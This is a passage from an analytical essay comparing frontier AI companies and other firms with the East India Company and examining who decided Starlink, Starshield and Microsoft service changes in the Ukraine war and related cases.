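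Singh and Reuel illustrate each mode with one case. The EU weakens companies through its Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks and submit to outside audits, or face fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, strengthens the Chinese state by censoring discussion of subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The Trump administration strengthens companies by removing rules and promoting Stargate. Singh and Reuel describe Stargate in one passage as a $500 billion investment that the US Department of Energy intends to make, and in another as a public-private partnership among OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. The discrepancy matters because a company that depends on public money is in a weaker position towards its government than one with private backers.

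Singh and Reuel's example of a company weakening a state is Meta, whose platforms Russia used to interfere in the 2016 American presidential election. They cite a study of Russian internet trolls and betting markets which suggested that the trolls had helped Donald Trump, although betting odds are only indirect evidence of how people voted. The interference looks more like one state acting against another through a company's product. Singh and Reuel admit that it is hard to tell whether firms such as Meta and OpenAI undermine states deliberately or serve as neutral intermediaries. They also report that Russia banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022, when Meta's platforms were carrying dissent and Ukrainian views to Russians, so a territorial state could still shut the company out.

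The cases show that influence runs in both directions. But with only one case for each mode, they cannot show which direction is more common or whether companies are gaining power relative to states overall. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no quantitative measures and that what looks like a loss of state power may be a delay while governments adapt. Their definition of power also does not separate influence from authority. For example, a lobbyist who gets a law softened has influenced the state, but only the state can enact the law.

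*The Invisible Charter*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concentrates on countries that cannot audit, replicate or refuse the AI systems they use. It argues that frontier laboratories are repeating the East India Company's path from trade to government, but much faster. It calls the process a "Dependency Erosion Pipeline". A country first relies on a laboratory's models and programming interfaces, then the laboratory's choices become norms for the country, and eventually the country suffers "cognitive sovereignty loss", which seems to mean that it no longer controls the terms in which its people think and decide. The paper proposes fairer access to computing power, mandatory transparency about how models behave, and interoperability with guarantees that customers can leave.

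Good evidence supports the first step, dependence. Fortune (2025) reported that France and the United Arab Emirates were funding an AI campus, described as Europe's largest, on American infrastructure. Caplan and Mateen similarly argue that health systems that adopt frontier AI for triage or medical imaging come to depend on a supply chain they do not control and cannot reproduce.

The later steps are the weakest part of the argument, because a country that depends on a foreign supplier may also become warier of it. The Dokdo answer led South Koreans to work on their own models, the opposite of what the pipeline predicts. But South Korea is rich and technically advanced, and the paper is mainly about countries with fewer alternatives. A researcher could test the mechanism by comparing similar countries with different levels of reliance, to see whether rules and public debates moved further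 towards the laboratories' preferences in the more reliant ones.

The comparison with the East India Company also leaves out the speed of communication. A voyage between Europe and Asia took about five months, so the Company's officers had to make decisions long before London could hear of them. AI companies' products reach foreign users almost instantly, but a government's orders can reach the companies almost as quickly. Fast communication may spread dependence on AI companies while making it harder for them to build a distant, self-directed government like the East India Company's.

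### Can a company rule without an army?

Woods, in *Tech Firms Are Not Sovereigns*, rejects the comparison between technology firms and states. He notes that John Perry Barlow declared in 1996 that governments had no sovereignty in cyberspace, but governments went on to assert their authority there. In his view, technology firms have no more claim to sovereignty than other large companies such as Walmart or Coca-Cola. He thinks the important contest is between states, over which of them will govern global firms and how. A company's apparent power over a foreign ministry may actually be the power of its home state.

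The facts about territory and law support Woods. Yew and colleagues quote the observation that companies "do not possess sovereign territory" even though they have headquarters somewhere. Frontier AI companies are legal persons because a state incorporated them, and their contracts and patents have value because courts enforce them. States also chose to give platforms the freedom they enjoyed from the 1990s. Kohl calls this grant "self-mutilating" but argues that by making it, states exercised and confirmed their territorial sovereignty. On that reading, the EU's later rules for platforms took back some of that freedom.

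An AI company has the same legal status as Coca-Cola, but it can be harder to replace. People who can't get Coca-Cola can drink something else, while a ministry with a single AI supplier may not be able to switch in time. The company's home state can discipline it, but that is little help to the ministry, which cannot.

The legal scholar Moritz Schramm develops this reply in *Infrastructural Ordering* (2026), arguing that companies take part in global governance when they control systems that others must rely on in order to act. He sets three conditions. Others must depend on the system across important areas of life, such as defence, the economy and communication. Replacing it must be very costly or practically impossible. Its operator must also be able to direct or block what people do around the world through the technology itself, not only by announcing rules. A satellite operator, for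 example, can stop people from using a connection by switching it off, while a ban on a website may go unenforced.

Schramm's conditions exclude many large firms, such as an online shop that customers can easily leave or a company that people depend on only for everyday shopping. Following the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder, he treats infrastructure as a relation, so the same system can be essential to one user and trivial to another. Starlink, for example, became essential to Ukraine's army because of the Russian invasion. Schramm names the foundation models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among his examples, but he claims only that such models "approach infrastructural status" when other actors cannot act without continued access to them.

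By those conditions, an AI company's power differs from customer to customer. The case for calling it sovereign is good when a ministry's systems run on a single model, but poor when an office uses a chatbot to draft letters, since several laboratories could do the same job. Competition among laboratories weakens the case more than it would for a satellite network with no close rival. However, the interlocking deals Caplan and Mateen describe strengthen the argument, because laboratories that share investors, clouds and chip suppliers may be poor substitutes for one another in a crisis.

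Buying a "sovereign" AI system may not solve the problem either. Yew and colleagues compare companies that sell such systems with the twentieth-century American and British oil companies that held exclusive rights over land in the Middle East. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies went abroad for a resource that was already there, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing one. This difference makes dependence on AI harder to escape in one respect. The oil states could eventually nationalise wells on their own soil, but a government cannot seize a model that runs in another country. Even a government that owns the data centre and has a copy of the model may still need foreign chips and expertise to build the next model.

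Schramm's reply refutes the idea that only someone with an army can rule. An operator that decides what a ministry can do, and answers to nobody the ministry can reach, in practice governs part of the ministry's work. But the reply does not show that the operator is sovereign, and Schramm himself questions how independent many such companies are of the states behind them.

A frontier AI company is best described as a private governor of certain activities, with wide discretion but subject to a public authority. A party in Deudney's sense does not have to be sovereign. Virginia, for example, still took part in a system of mutual restraint after 1789, when it no longer had the final say. But a foreign state that accepted an AI company's promise would also need an assurance from the company's home state.

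## How have states taken control of private coercive power before?

A home state can vouch for a company's promise only if it can make the company obey. Britain took a long time to gain that power over the English East India Company, which conquered Bengal, in eastern India, in 1757. Parliament increased its control in several steps before the British government took over the Company's territories in 1858. The case therefore offers some evidence of how a state subordinates a company and what delays it.

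### How the Company came to claim a right to rule

The East India Company gained its governing powers gradually. Its charter of 1600 allowed it to make laws and punish offenders, as long as the laws did not conflict with England's. From 1661 it could send out warships and soldiers, and in 1669 the Crown gave it control of Bombay. Neither the Crown nor Parliament could simply take these grants back, and Srivastava notes that nobody had settled who had final authority.

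After the East India Company conquered Bengal, the question of who had final authority became harder to avoid. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect taxes in Bengal, which let it tax ten million people, about twice the population of England. Robert Clive, who had led the conquest, told Parliament in 1769 that the Company were "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country" with an army of 50,000 men, and did not mention a grant from anyone.

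Srivastava's evidence that the directors in London came to share Clive's view comes from the minutes of their meetings. According to the appendix to her study, she photographed minutes at the British Library from 14,400 meetings held between 1678 and 1780, and later added those of 2,340 meetings up to 1795 from a commercial digital archive. Software could not read the handwriting, so she skimmed most of the minutes herself, often using indexes made by the Company's record-keepers. She read the minutes of 600 special shareholder sessions in full, because shareholders had to approve every new charter.

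Few people then used the word "sovereignty", so Srivastava counted how often the directors discussed claims about the Company's "rights" in each year from 1750 to 1775. These discussions became more frequent around peace agreements with the French and Dutch companies, and again after the Company acquired the diwani. They peaked in 1773, when Parliament regulated the Company. She concludes that "war awakens sovereigns", because whenever the Company made peace, it had to explain by what authority it held territory. In 1698 the directors had asked Parliament to protect their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but when they petitioned against regulation in the 1770s, they spoke only of rights.

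The change of wording is weak evidence by itself. Srivastava also quotes a 1783 petition in which the directors complained of losing their "rights and privileges", so the older language had not disappeared. A company can defend its right to appoint its own officials, as the directors often did, without claiming to rule anybody. The peak in 1773 may show only that Parliament was threatening the directors. The minutes record decisions, not debates, so they cannot show how many directors held the stronger view.

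The clearest claims came from India, where Warren Hastings, the Company's governor-general, wrote that its rights over Benares came from the law and custom of the Mughal empire, "and not by the provisions of any British Act of Parliament". Edmund Burke, a politician who had once defended the Company, read this out at Hastings's trial in the House of Lords. He argued that Parliament had never given anyone absolute power and that no legitimate government could do so.

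### Five acts in a hundred years

Parliament took control of the Company through five main acts. The intervals in the table run from the conquest of Bengal in 1757.

| Act | Years after the conquest | What prompted it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1773 | 16 | The Company needed a government loan | Parliament created the post of governor-general |
| 1784 | 27 | Wars and misrule in India | Six government commissioners gained the final say over Indian affairs |
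| 1813 | 56 | The charter was about to expire, and other merchants wanted to trade with India | The Company lost its monopoly of trade with India |
| 1833 | 76 | The charter was about to expire again, and merchants wanted access to China | The Company stopped trading and only governed |
| 1858 | 101 | A revolt across northern India in 1857 | The British government ruled India directly |

Parliament and the East India Company first quarrelled over money. In 1767 the directors argued that the government had no claim to a share of Bengal's taxes. After a parliamentary inquiry they agreed to pay £400,000 a year, but the agreement did not settle who owned Bengal. Within three years the Company could not pay, because of corruption, wars and the loss of its American tea trade to Dutch smugglers. The prime minister, Lord North, offered the Company £1.5 million if it accepted a governor-general in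 India. Parliament also resolved that the Company's territory and its "military and civil powers" belonged by right to the state. The directors replied that they would rather refuse the money.

North backed down on the question of ownership. He also left the Company's trading monopoly alone, because it was the main channel by which Indian wealth reached Britain. The Company's debts gave Parliament a chance to intervene, but the state's interest in the revenue discouraged it from going far. Members of Parliament also had private reasons for caution. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026), a working paper from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, reports that nearly a quarter of them held Company stock at one stage.

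Even after the act of 1773, Parliament struggled to remove Hastings. In June 1782 it called on the directors to dismiss him for unlawfully imprisoning the raja of Benares. They agreed in August, but by October Hastings was gaining ground in a war against the Marathas, a rival Indian power, and the directors changed their minds. He resigned and left in 1785. The Company's officers could start a major war and agree the terms of peace in the time it took to send a letter to India and receive a reply.

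In 1783 the British government proposed replacing the East India Company's council with one that ministers would appoint. The House of Lords rejected the bill and the ministry fell. The milder act of 1784 left the Company its charter but gave the government authority over its forces and forbade it to pursue conquest. The Company nevertheless fought Mysore, in southern India, twice more before 1800, and its forces kept growing. By 1800, Srivastava reports, its army was larger than England's.

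Hastings's trial ended in acquittal in 1795. The directors voted him a pension of £5,000 a year and offered to pay his legal costs, but the government's commissioners allowed £4,000 and no costs. It was a small matter, but it showed that the commissioners could overrule the directors on the Company's own spending.

Terzi and Marcuzzi, in the newspaper article *Musk as a monopolist*, date Britain's serious control of the East India Company only from 1858, which seems too late. By the 1790s the government could usually make the Company's directors obey, though it took longer to control officers in India. The delay still did great harm, mostly to Indians, who suffered famine and war under the Company. Parliament's control of the Company gave them little say, because they could not vote in its elections.

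### How states gave up private force together

Britain's treatment of the Company was part of a wider change that the political scientist Janice Thomson described in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994). For centuries states had relied on outsiders for much of their fighting. According to her figures, as quoted on the blog Posthegemony (2006), foreigners made up 54 per cent of Britain's army in 1701 and 66 per cent of Prussia's in 1743. Trading companies could raise armies and make treaties. By 1900 states had ended most of these practices. The Hudson's Bay Company, which had once governed much of what is now Canada, survived as an ordinary business.

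States had liked private force because it was cheap, but it also had consequences they did not intend, as Laboratorium's *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005) recounts. Sailors, for instance, moved between navies, merchant ships and pirate crews, so a government that encouraged plunder in wartime could not easily stop it afterwards. No single government imposed control of private force on the rest. Thomson attributes the change to rulers acting together, each of whom wanted power and wealth for his own state.

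Privateering shows how such an agreement worked. A privateer was a private ship with a government licence to capture enemy merchant vessels. In 1854, at the start of the Crimean War, Britain and France agreed not to issue these licences. Two years later the states that made peace in Paris signed a declaration that "Privateering is, and remains, abolished". The text, as reproduced in Fandom's *Paris Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*, bound only the powers that joined, so a state that stayed out could not count on protection from other states' privateers. The restraint was mutual, and each state could keep its promise because it controlled the licences and a captain who raided without one was a pirate.

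The international relations scholar Bryan Mabee doubts that agreement was the main reason states gained control of private violence at sea. His *Pirates, Privateers and the Political Economy of Private Violence* (2009) attributes the change mainly to stronger navies, the decline of trade monopolies and the growth of industrial capitalism. Merchants had armed their ships because nobody else protected them, and they had less need to once navies did. The Crimean War partly supports this explanation. Britain and France had the largest navies, and they gave up privateering when they no longer much needed it. Mabee also objects that Thomson's distinction between state and private force hardly existed when kings treated their countries as family property.

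The United States, which had long relied on privateers to make up for a small navy, refused to sign the 1856 Paris Declaration abolishing privateering. Crawford dates the formal reversal of this policy to the Kennedy administration, more than a century later, when the United States joined a 1958 convention that defined warships as vessels of a state's navy under a commissioned officer. Privateering had died out long before then.

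The rule against mercenaries is weaker. *Challenging the Strength of the Anti-Mercenary Norm (2018)* examines documents from the Napoleonic Wars to decolonisation and finds that policymakers were largely indifferent to mercenaries and governments compromised the rule when their interests required it. Posthegemony quotes an estimate that private military companies had 15,000 to 20,000 people in Iraq during the war, which made them the second-largest force on the American side. States can evidently hire private force again when it suits them, although most of these contractors worked for a government or with its permission.

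### A weapon that began in government hands

The United States did not have to take control of nuclear weapons back from private companies, because firms such as DuPont had built and run plants for the wartime bomb project as government contractors. Congress wrote the government's control into law in August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The opening of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* acknowledges that the effect of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined".

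The act provided for government control of the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Section 11, which the American signals intelligence agency reproduced in *New Laws* (1946), barred new patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. It also revoked existing ones and promised their owners fair compensation.

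Private companies gained more freedom in two stages. In 1954 Congress substantially rewrote the act and allowed them to build and run reactors under licence, but the government still owned the enriched uranium and plutonium inside. It gave up that ownership in 1964, eighteen years after the first act. According to notes to the statute on the legal reference site CustomsMobile, the 1964 law left the government's powers of control and regulation unaffected. A company could now own the material, but it still needed the state's permission to hold it.

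Britain had to take powers back from a company that had grown used to them. The American government could start with complete control and relax it as it learned more, and no company had an army or tax revenue with which to resist. Fissionable material was also convenient to control because it was scarce and hard to make. But national ownership did not restrain other states, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

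### Space companies as a modern comparison

Marcuzzi and Terzi compare the East India companies with today's space industry, especially SpaceX. SpaceX launched less than 10 per cent of the mass sent into orbit worldwide in 2014 and close to 80 per cent in 2025. It lowered its costs by landing and reusing its boosters, which pays only if a company launches often. To create enough demand, it built Starlink, which accounted for 72 per cent of its launches in 2025.

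They find five features in common. The chartered companies served commercial and national purposes, operated where law was weak, held monopolies, blurred private and public interests, and grew amid rivalry between states. The argument depends mostly on rivalry. A government that fears falling behind another power has little reason to restrain its leading company, so it waits until a crisis forces it to act. In 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to retire the capsule that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours. The exchange showed that the government depended on SpaceX and that SpaceX also had a good deal to lose.

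The comparison between space companies and the East India Company is weaker on law. Marcuzzi and Terzi say that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has no court or police. But the treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires the state to authorise and supervise them. No such treaty covered the East India Company's officers in Bengal.

Space has no inhabitants to conquer or tax. The East India Company's history suggests that this affects how companies accumulate power, though Marcuzzi and Terzi, who accept the difference, think it does not. Bengal's taxes paid for an army, and most of Srivastava's evidence that the Company claimed to rule in its own right comes from the years after it began collecting them. SpaceX relies on customers and a great deal of government business, which is a much less independent source of income than taxes.

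### Where the comparison with AI companies breaks down

Marcuzzi and Terzi suggest in passing that the same forces may apply to AI. Rivalry between the United States and China gives both governments a reason to be lenient with their leading AI companies, and ministries may come to depend on those companies as the British treasury depended on Bengal. But several conditions that shaped the Company's history are missing in the case of AI.

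AI companies are changing faster than the East India Company did. Parliament passed its first major act to regulate that company sixteen years after the conquest of Bengal. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a similar delay would last until 2038, and AI companies have already replaced their leading models many times. A legislature that waits for a crisis, as Parliament did, might find that the company it meant to regulate has become a very different one. A crisis could also be much harder to recover from if it involved a system that acts within minutes.

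Distance helped the Company escape control, but it also protected Britain from the Company. In the early nineteenth century Parliament complained that such a body would endanger "the stability of the state" if its wealth were closer. An AI company's products reach the public at home as soon as they reach anyone else, so its home state has more to fear from it than Britain had from the Company.

Most of the leading AI companies' data centres are within easy reach of their home states' officials, unlike the East India Company's forts in India. But a trained model is a file, and if someone steals it or the company publishes it, closing the data centre will not bring it back. The American government could own every gram of plutonium in the country, but it would have difficulty owning every copy of a model. Advanced chips are more like plutonium, because they are physical objects that few factories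 can make.

The most important difference between the East India Company and an AI company is where their capabilities came from. The East India Company's privileges came from a charter that expired, so Parliament could regularly demand something in return for renewing it, as it did in 1813 and 1833. An AI company needs no special charter to train a model, and its corporate status does not normally lapse. Legislators will therefore have no similar occasion to set terms unless they create a licence or the company needs public money, as the East India Company did in 1773.

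The government also lacks the knowledge that the American government already had in 1946, so if it took over an AI company, it would still need the company's staff. Britain had a similar problem when it took over the East India Company's army after 1858. Thousands of the Company's European soldiers objected to being transferred to the Crown without new terms, and many took their discharge and went home.

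## What did Starlink and Microsoft decide in the Ukraine war?

SpaceX and Microsoft, two American companies on which Ukraine has relied since Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, have published nothing like the East India Company's minutes, which let historians follow how its directors argued for their powers. The evidence comes from social media posts, interviews, company statements and news reports that often rely on unnamed sources, and the accounts conflict. Five questions help to compare the companies' decisions: who made them, on what authority, which government could overrule them, what remedy the affected state had, and what changed afterwards.

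### Starlink in 2022

As the invasion began, Russian hackers disabled modems on a commercial satellite network that Ukraine's army used. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital affairs, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals, the dishes that connect users to SpaceX's satellites. Musk replied within about ten hours that the service was active. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said in March 2022 that the company had spent weeks seeking permission to operate in Ukraine and took the minister's tweet as permission. Ukraine had therefore invited the company in, but no published agreement set out when SpaceX could limit or withdraw the service.

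The limits mattered that September, when Ukraine sent explosive sea drones against the Russian fleet in Crimea and the drones lost their connection. A year later, Walter Isaacson wrote in a biography of Musk that Musk had secretly told his engineers that night to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast (Snopes, 2023). Musk immediately objected that the regions "were not activated" and that SpaceX had deactivated nothing, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*.

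Isaacson corrected himself in two posts on X, which KTVZ reproduces. He wrote that the Ukrainians had thought coverage reached Crimea, and that when they found it did not, they asked Musk to enable it and Musk refused. Isaacson had believed that Musk made the policy on the night of the attack, but Musk now told him he had only reaffirmed an older one. This version still depends on Musk's word. The Washington Post, which had published an extract from the book, corrected the extract in slightly different terms. According to The Daily Wire, the Post wrote that Musk had "already disabled" the coverage before the attack, which suggests that it had once been on.

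Musk has given more than one reason for the refusal. Fortune (2023) reported that he said in 2023 that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". In November 2026 he told a New York Times conference that the coverage was off because of American sanctions on Russia and that turning it on would have needed the State Department's approval, according to UA.News' *Musk Explained Why He Is Restricting Ukraine's Use of Starlink* (2026). Both could be true, since sanctions might explain why there was no coverage, and fear of escalation might explain why he did not want any. Musk said in September 2023 that he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn on the coverage, and that none came.

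In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious decision, made in late September 2022 while Ukrainian troops were trying to retake the southern region of Kherson. Three people familiar with the command said Musk told a senior engineer in California to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, according to the Reuters account reprinted in Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Euromaidan Press' summary of the report, *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*, says soldiers lost communications, surveillance drones disconnected and artillery units struggled to find targets. A Ukrainian military official told Reuters that a plan to encircle Russian forces at Beryslav "stalled entirely".

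SpaceX called the report inaccurate, according to the news-summary site Particle.news. The evidence for the outage is stronger than the evidence for Musk's alleged order, because Ukrainian officers and advisers described the outage's effects independently of the people who said he had ordered it. Ukraine recaptured Beryslav and Kherson city that autumn, so the outage delayed the advance at most.

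If the accounts are right, Musk declined to extend Starlink service over Crimea, but near Kherson he withdrew it in the middle of a battle from people who had built their tactics around it. That is the difference that matters for domination. In March 2025, four months before Reuters published its report, Musk promised on X that Starlink would never turn off Ukraine's terminals.

### Contracts and whitelists

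In February 2023 Shotwell said that SpaceX had never meant Starlink to be a weapon and had limited Ukraine's use of it to control drones. In June the Pentagon announced a contract with SpaceX to supply Starlink to Ukraine, but withheld the terms. Ukraine also uses Starshield, SpaceX's version for military and government customers, which runs on the same satellites. Military Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the Pentagon as Starshield's biggest customer. The United States thus gained rights it could enforce against SpaceX, but Ukraine did not gain the same rights by using the service as the Pentagon's beneficiary.

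Early in 2026 Ukraine found Starlink terminals on Russian drones, which were hard to shoot down because they flew low, resisted jamming and had an operator steering them in real time. Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced a government resolution allowing only registered terminals to work. UNN's *Ukraine launches Starlink "whitelist" in response to Russian use of terminals* reported that SpaceX applied this "whitelist". Soldiers registered through a separate secure channel. The ministry soon said that terminals held by Russian troops in occupied areas had stopped working, according to UNN's *How Starlink verification works in Ukraine*.

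In this case Ukraine, the affected state, made the rule and SpaceX carried it out. According to UNN's *Starlink's "whitelist"*, the scheme also let approved terminals work only when stationary or moving slowly. SpaceX had shown that it could block particular terminals and limit how fast the others could move while in use, and Ukraine had agreed to both measures for its own protection.

President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told reporters in August that his defence ministry had then wanted to use Starlink over Russian territory. The ministry believed that SpaceX had agreed and that only Washington's approval was missing. Zelenskyy asked Trump, who was willing to discuss the idea within his administration if SpaceX was ready to proceed. Zelenskyy also raised the cost, more than $1 billion, with European leaders. When he and Trump next met, Trump complained that Zelenskyy had deceived him, because Musk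 had refused. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says* adds that Zelenskyy heard Musk considered the idea a major escalation. All of this is Zelenskyy's account, and Trump may have been glad that someone else refused the request.

### The Starshield slowdown

In mid-October 2026 Starshield terminals on fast-moving Ukrainian drones began losing their connection. By 15 October the terminals worked in motion again, but only at speeds up to about 160 kilometres per hour. The cap interfered with strike drones and with interceptors that chase Russian attack drones. Ukraine's relations with Washington were already bad. Trump blamed Ukraine's attacks on Russian refineries for high fuel prices before the November elections, and Musk had written that Zelenskyy had "gone too far".

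Musk said on X that the American government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limit was up to the military and ultimately the president. Two American officials and a Western official partly supported him, telling Reuters that the Pentagon had received a message from inside the White House that it needed to slow the service. They did not name the sender, and a senior official denied that the president had made any such request.

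*Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reported that Musk himself had ordered the slowdown. Some officials told the newspaper that Musk had acted alone, while another person said he had first spoken to Trump and several senior officials. The two reports are compatible if someone in the White House asked for the slowdown and Musk gave the instruction. But the newspaper also reported that SpaceX staff afterwards called the White House to agree to say that the company and the White House had coordinated beforehand. SpaceX probably would not have needed to do that if it had a clear written order.

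American officials also disagreed about whose decision it was. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon had given no directive and Starlink could make decisions about its own terms of service. Trump told reporters it "wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon". Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelenskyy, said Ukraine could only guess who was deciding, according to Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?*

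Trump eventually phoned Musk to demand that he lift the limits, according to UA.News, and announced on 22 October that Musk had restored access. According to The Brussels Times' *Ukraine still reports issues with Starshield, despite Trump announcing restoration of access*, a source in Ukraine's defence ministry still saw signals drop at 161 kilometres per hour the next morning. The Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026) dates the end of the limits to 24 October at the latest.

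Zelenskyy reported a new cap on 12 November. He said that his forces tested the connection in different directions every day and kept getting the same result, and that SpaceX told the defence ministry the problem was technical. According to *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin* (Altman, 2026), a SpaceX official told Altman that the report of a new cap was false and that nothing had changed. Altman could not verify the Ukrainian claim, although the military analyst Rob Lee had heard the same from a unit at the front.

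Zelenskyy also argued that capping the service over land Russia occupied meant "partially recognizing" the territory as not Ukraine's, according to Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack*. He recalled that Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, had told him the government had more control over Starshield than SpaceX did, but Ukrainian officials now thought SpaceX had imposed the limits.

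All the formal remedies were in Washington. Nine senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, but he referred them to the Air Force, as EconoTimes' *Pentagon Watchdog Says Air Force Is Better Placed to Address Ukraine Inquiry* (2026) reported. He said it was a contractual matter, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, then wrote to Musk that Starshield was a service the government had bought and that SpaceX had no authority to change it on its own. He threatened to withhold support for funding the company's government systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *Himes Says Starshield Cuts Put SpaceX Contracts in Question* (2026).

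Himes's threat has some weight because the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and he is likely to chair the committee from January 2027. *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that two senators gave SpaceX until 30 November to answer questions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists Musk and Starlink among the subjects on which lawmakers in the incoming majority have promised oversight. Ukraine has no power to start these inquiries, though it can benefit from them.

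### Microsoft in Ukraine

On 13 January 2022, six weeks before Russia's invasion, Microsoft analysts found malicious software on Ukrainian government computers. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but it destroyed them. Hours before Russia's first missile strikes on 24 February, the analysts detected another destructive program, which they named FoxBlade. They warned Ukraine's government and updated Microsoft's antivirus software within three hours. The New York Times reported that Anne Neuberger, a White House official responsible for cyber security, then asked Microsoft to share details with Poland, the Baltic states and other European governments.

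Four days later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in a blog post that Microsoft was a company and not a government or a country, and that it was coordinating closely with Ukraine, the United States, the European Union and NATO. Microsoft didn't need anyone's order to detect the malware, since it was protecting software that its customers already used. But its analysts could see a state attack before most governments could, which gave them considerable influence over who learned of it and when.

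Microsoft also helped move government data out of Ukraine, where the law had required it to stay on domestic servers. In a June 2022 report, Microsoft said the move was possible because parliament had changed the law a week before the invasion. Parliament did adopt a law on cloud services on 17 February, and in March the cabinet, acting under martial law, allowed public bodies to keep their registers in data centres abroad. The move probably saved some records, because a Russian cruise missile hit a government data centre early in the war. Amazon also hosted Ukrainian state data, so Ukraine did not depend entirely on one supplier.

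Microsoft provided much of this help for free. By November 2022 it valued its support for Ukraine at more than $400 million, including free services promised through 2023. Smith announced that extension because the earlier offer was about to end. If a provider stops a free service, the recipient has fewer rights than a paying customer would.

### Two later decisions about other clients

In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person sanctioned. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court, but acknowledged that the two had been in contact throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned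 official. It remains disputed whether Microsoft closed the account or the court did so to keep the rest of its service.

In both versions, Microsoft or the court was adapting to American sanctions, and Microsoft was not choosing its own policy towards the court. In April 2025 Microsoft had promised European governments that it would legally challenge any order to suspend their cloud services, and that it would write this promise into its contracts with them. The promise is firmer than Musk's post because a customer can sue on a contract, but it leaves open what happens if Microsoft loses its challenge. In October 2025 the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative.

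The other decision concerned Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance unit. In August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale in Microsoft's cloud, mostly in the Netherlands. An earlier review that Microsoft commissioned had found no evidence that the Israeli military broke Microsoft's rules. Microsoft ordered another review, and in September Smith told staff that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

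Microsoft based this decision on its own business records because it does not read customers' content, and Smith credited the journalists with information the company could not have found itself. Israel had no obvious way to appeal, but it had alternatives. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data out of the Dutch data centre and planned to transfer it to Amazon. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The decision was meant to protect the Palestinians whose calls the unit had recorded, but they had no part in it.

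### The episodes compared

| Episode | Who decided | On what authority | Who could overrule | Remedy for the affected party | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink activation, 2022 | SpaceX, at Ukraine's request | A minister's tweet | The United States; Ukraine on its own soil | None needed yet | Ukraine's army came to depend on the service |
| Crimea refusal, 2022 | Musk | Company policy and, by his later account, US sanctions | The United States | Ask Musk or Washington | The Pentagon signed a contract in 2023 |
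| Kherson cut, 2022 (SpaceX disputes it) | Musk, according to Reuters's sources | None published | The United States | Complain afterwards | The alleged order became public in 2025 |
| Starlink whitelist, 2026 | Ukraine, with SpaceX | A Ukrainian government resolution | Ukraine; SpaceX could have declined | Amend its own resolution | SpaceX blocked terminals that Russians used |
| Starshield slowdown, October 2026 | Disputed: Musk, the White House or both | A US contract or SpaceX's terms of service | The US president | Appeal to Washington and SpaceX | Trump intervened; Ukraine reported a new cap in November |
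| Microsoft's help to Ukraine, from 2022 | Ukraine and Microsoft | Ukrainian law and agreements with Microsoft | The United States; European states hosting the data | Use another cloud | Ukraine kept state data abroad |
| International Criminal Court email, 2025 | Disputed: Microsoft or the court | US sanctions | The United States | Change supplier | The court chose a German alternative |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft | Its terms of service | Probably the United States | Move the data elsewhere | The unit reportedly turned to Amazon |

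For every decision except the whitelist, the table lists the United States as a government that could have overruled it. There are few cases, if any, in which it clearly did so before the affected party felt the effects.

### Sovereigns or contractors?

On one reading, these firms acted as sovereigns. Musk weighed the risk of a wider war and decided how far Ukraine could strike, which governments normally decide. If Reuters is right about Kherson, he also changed the course of a battle without a contract or an order. In the discussions about Russian territory, the American president treated Musk's refusal as final. Musk said in November 2026 that Ukraine's front line could collapse without Starlink.

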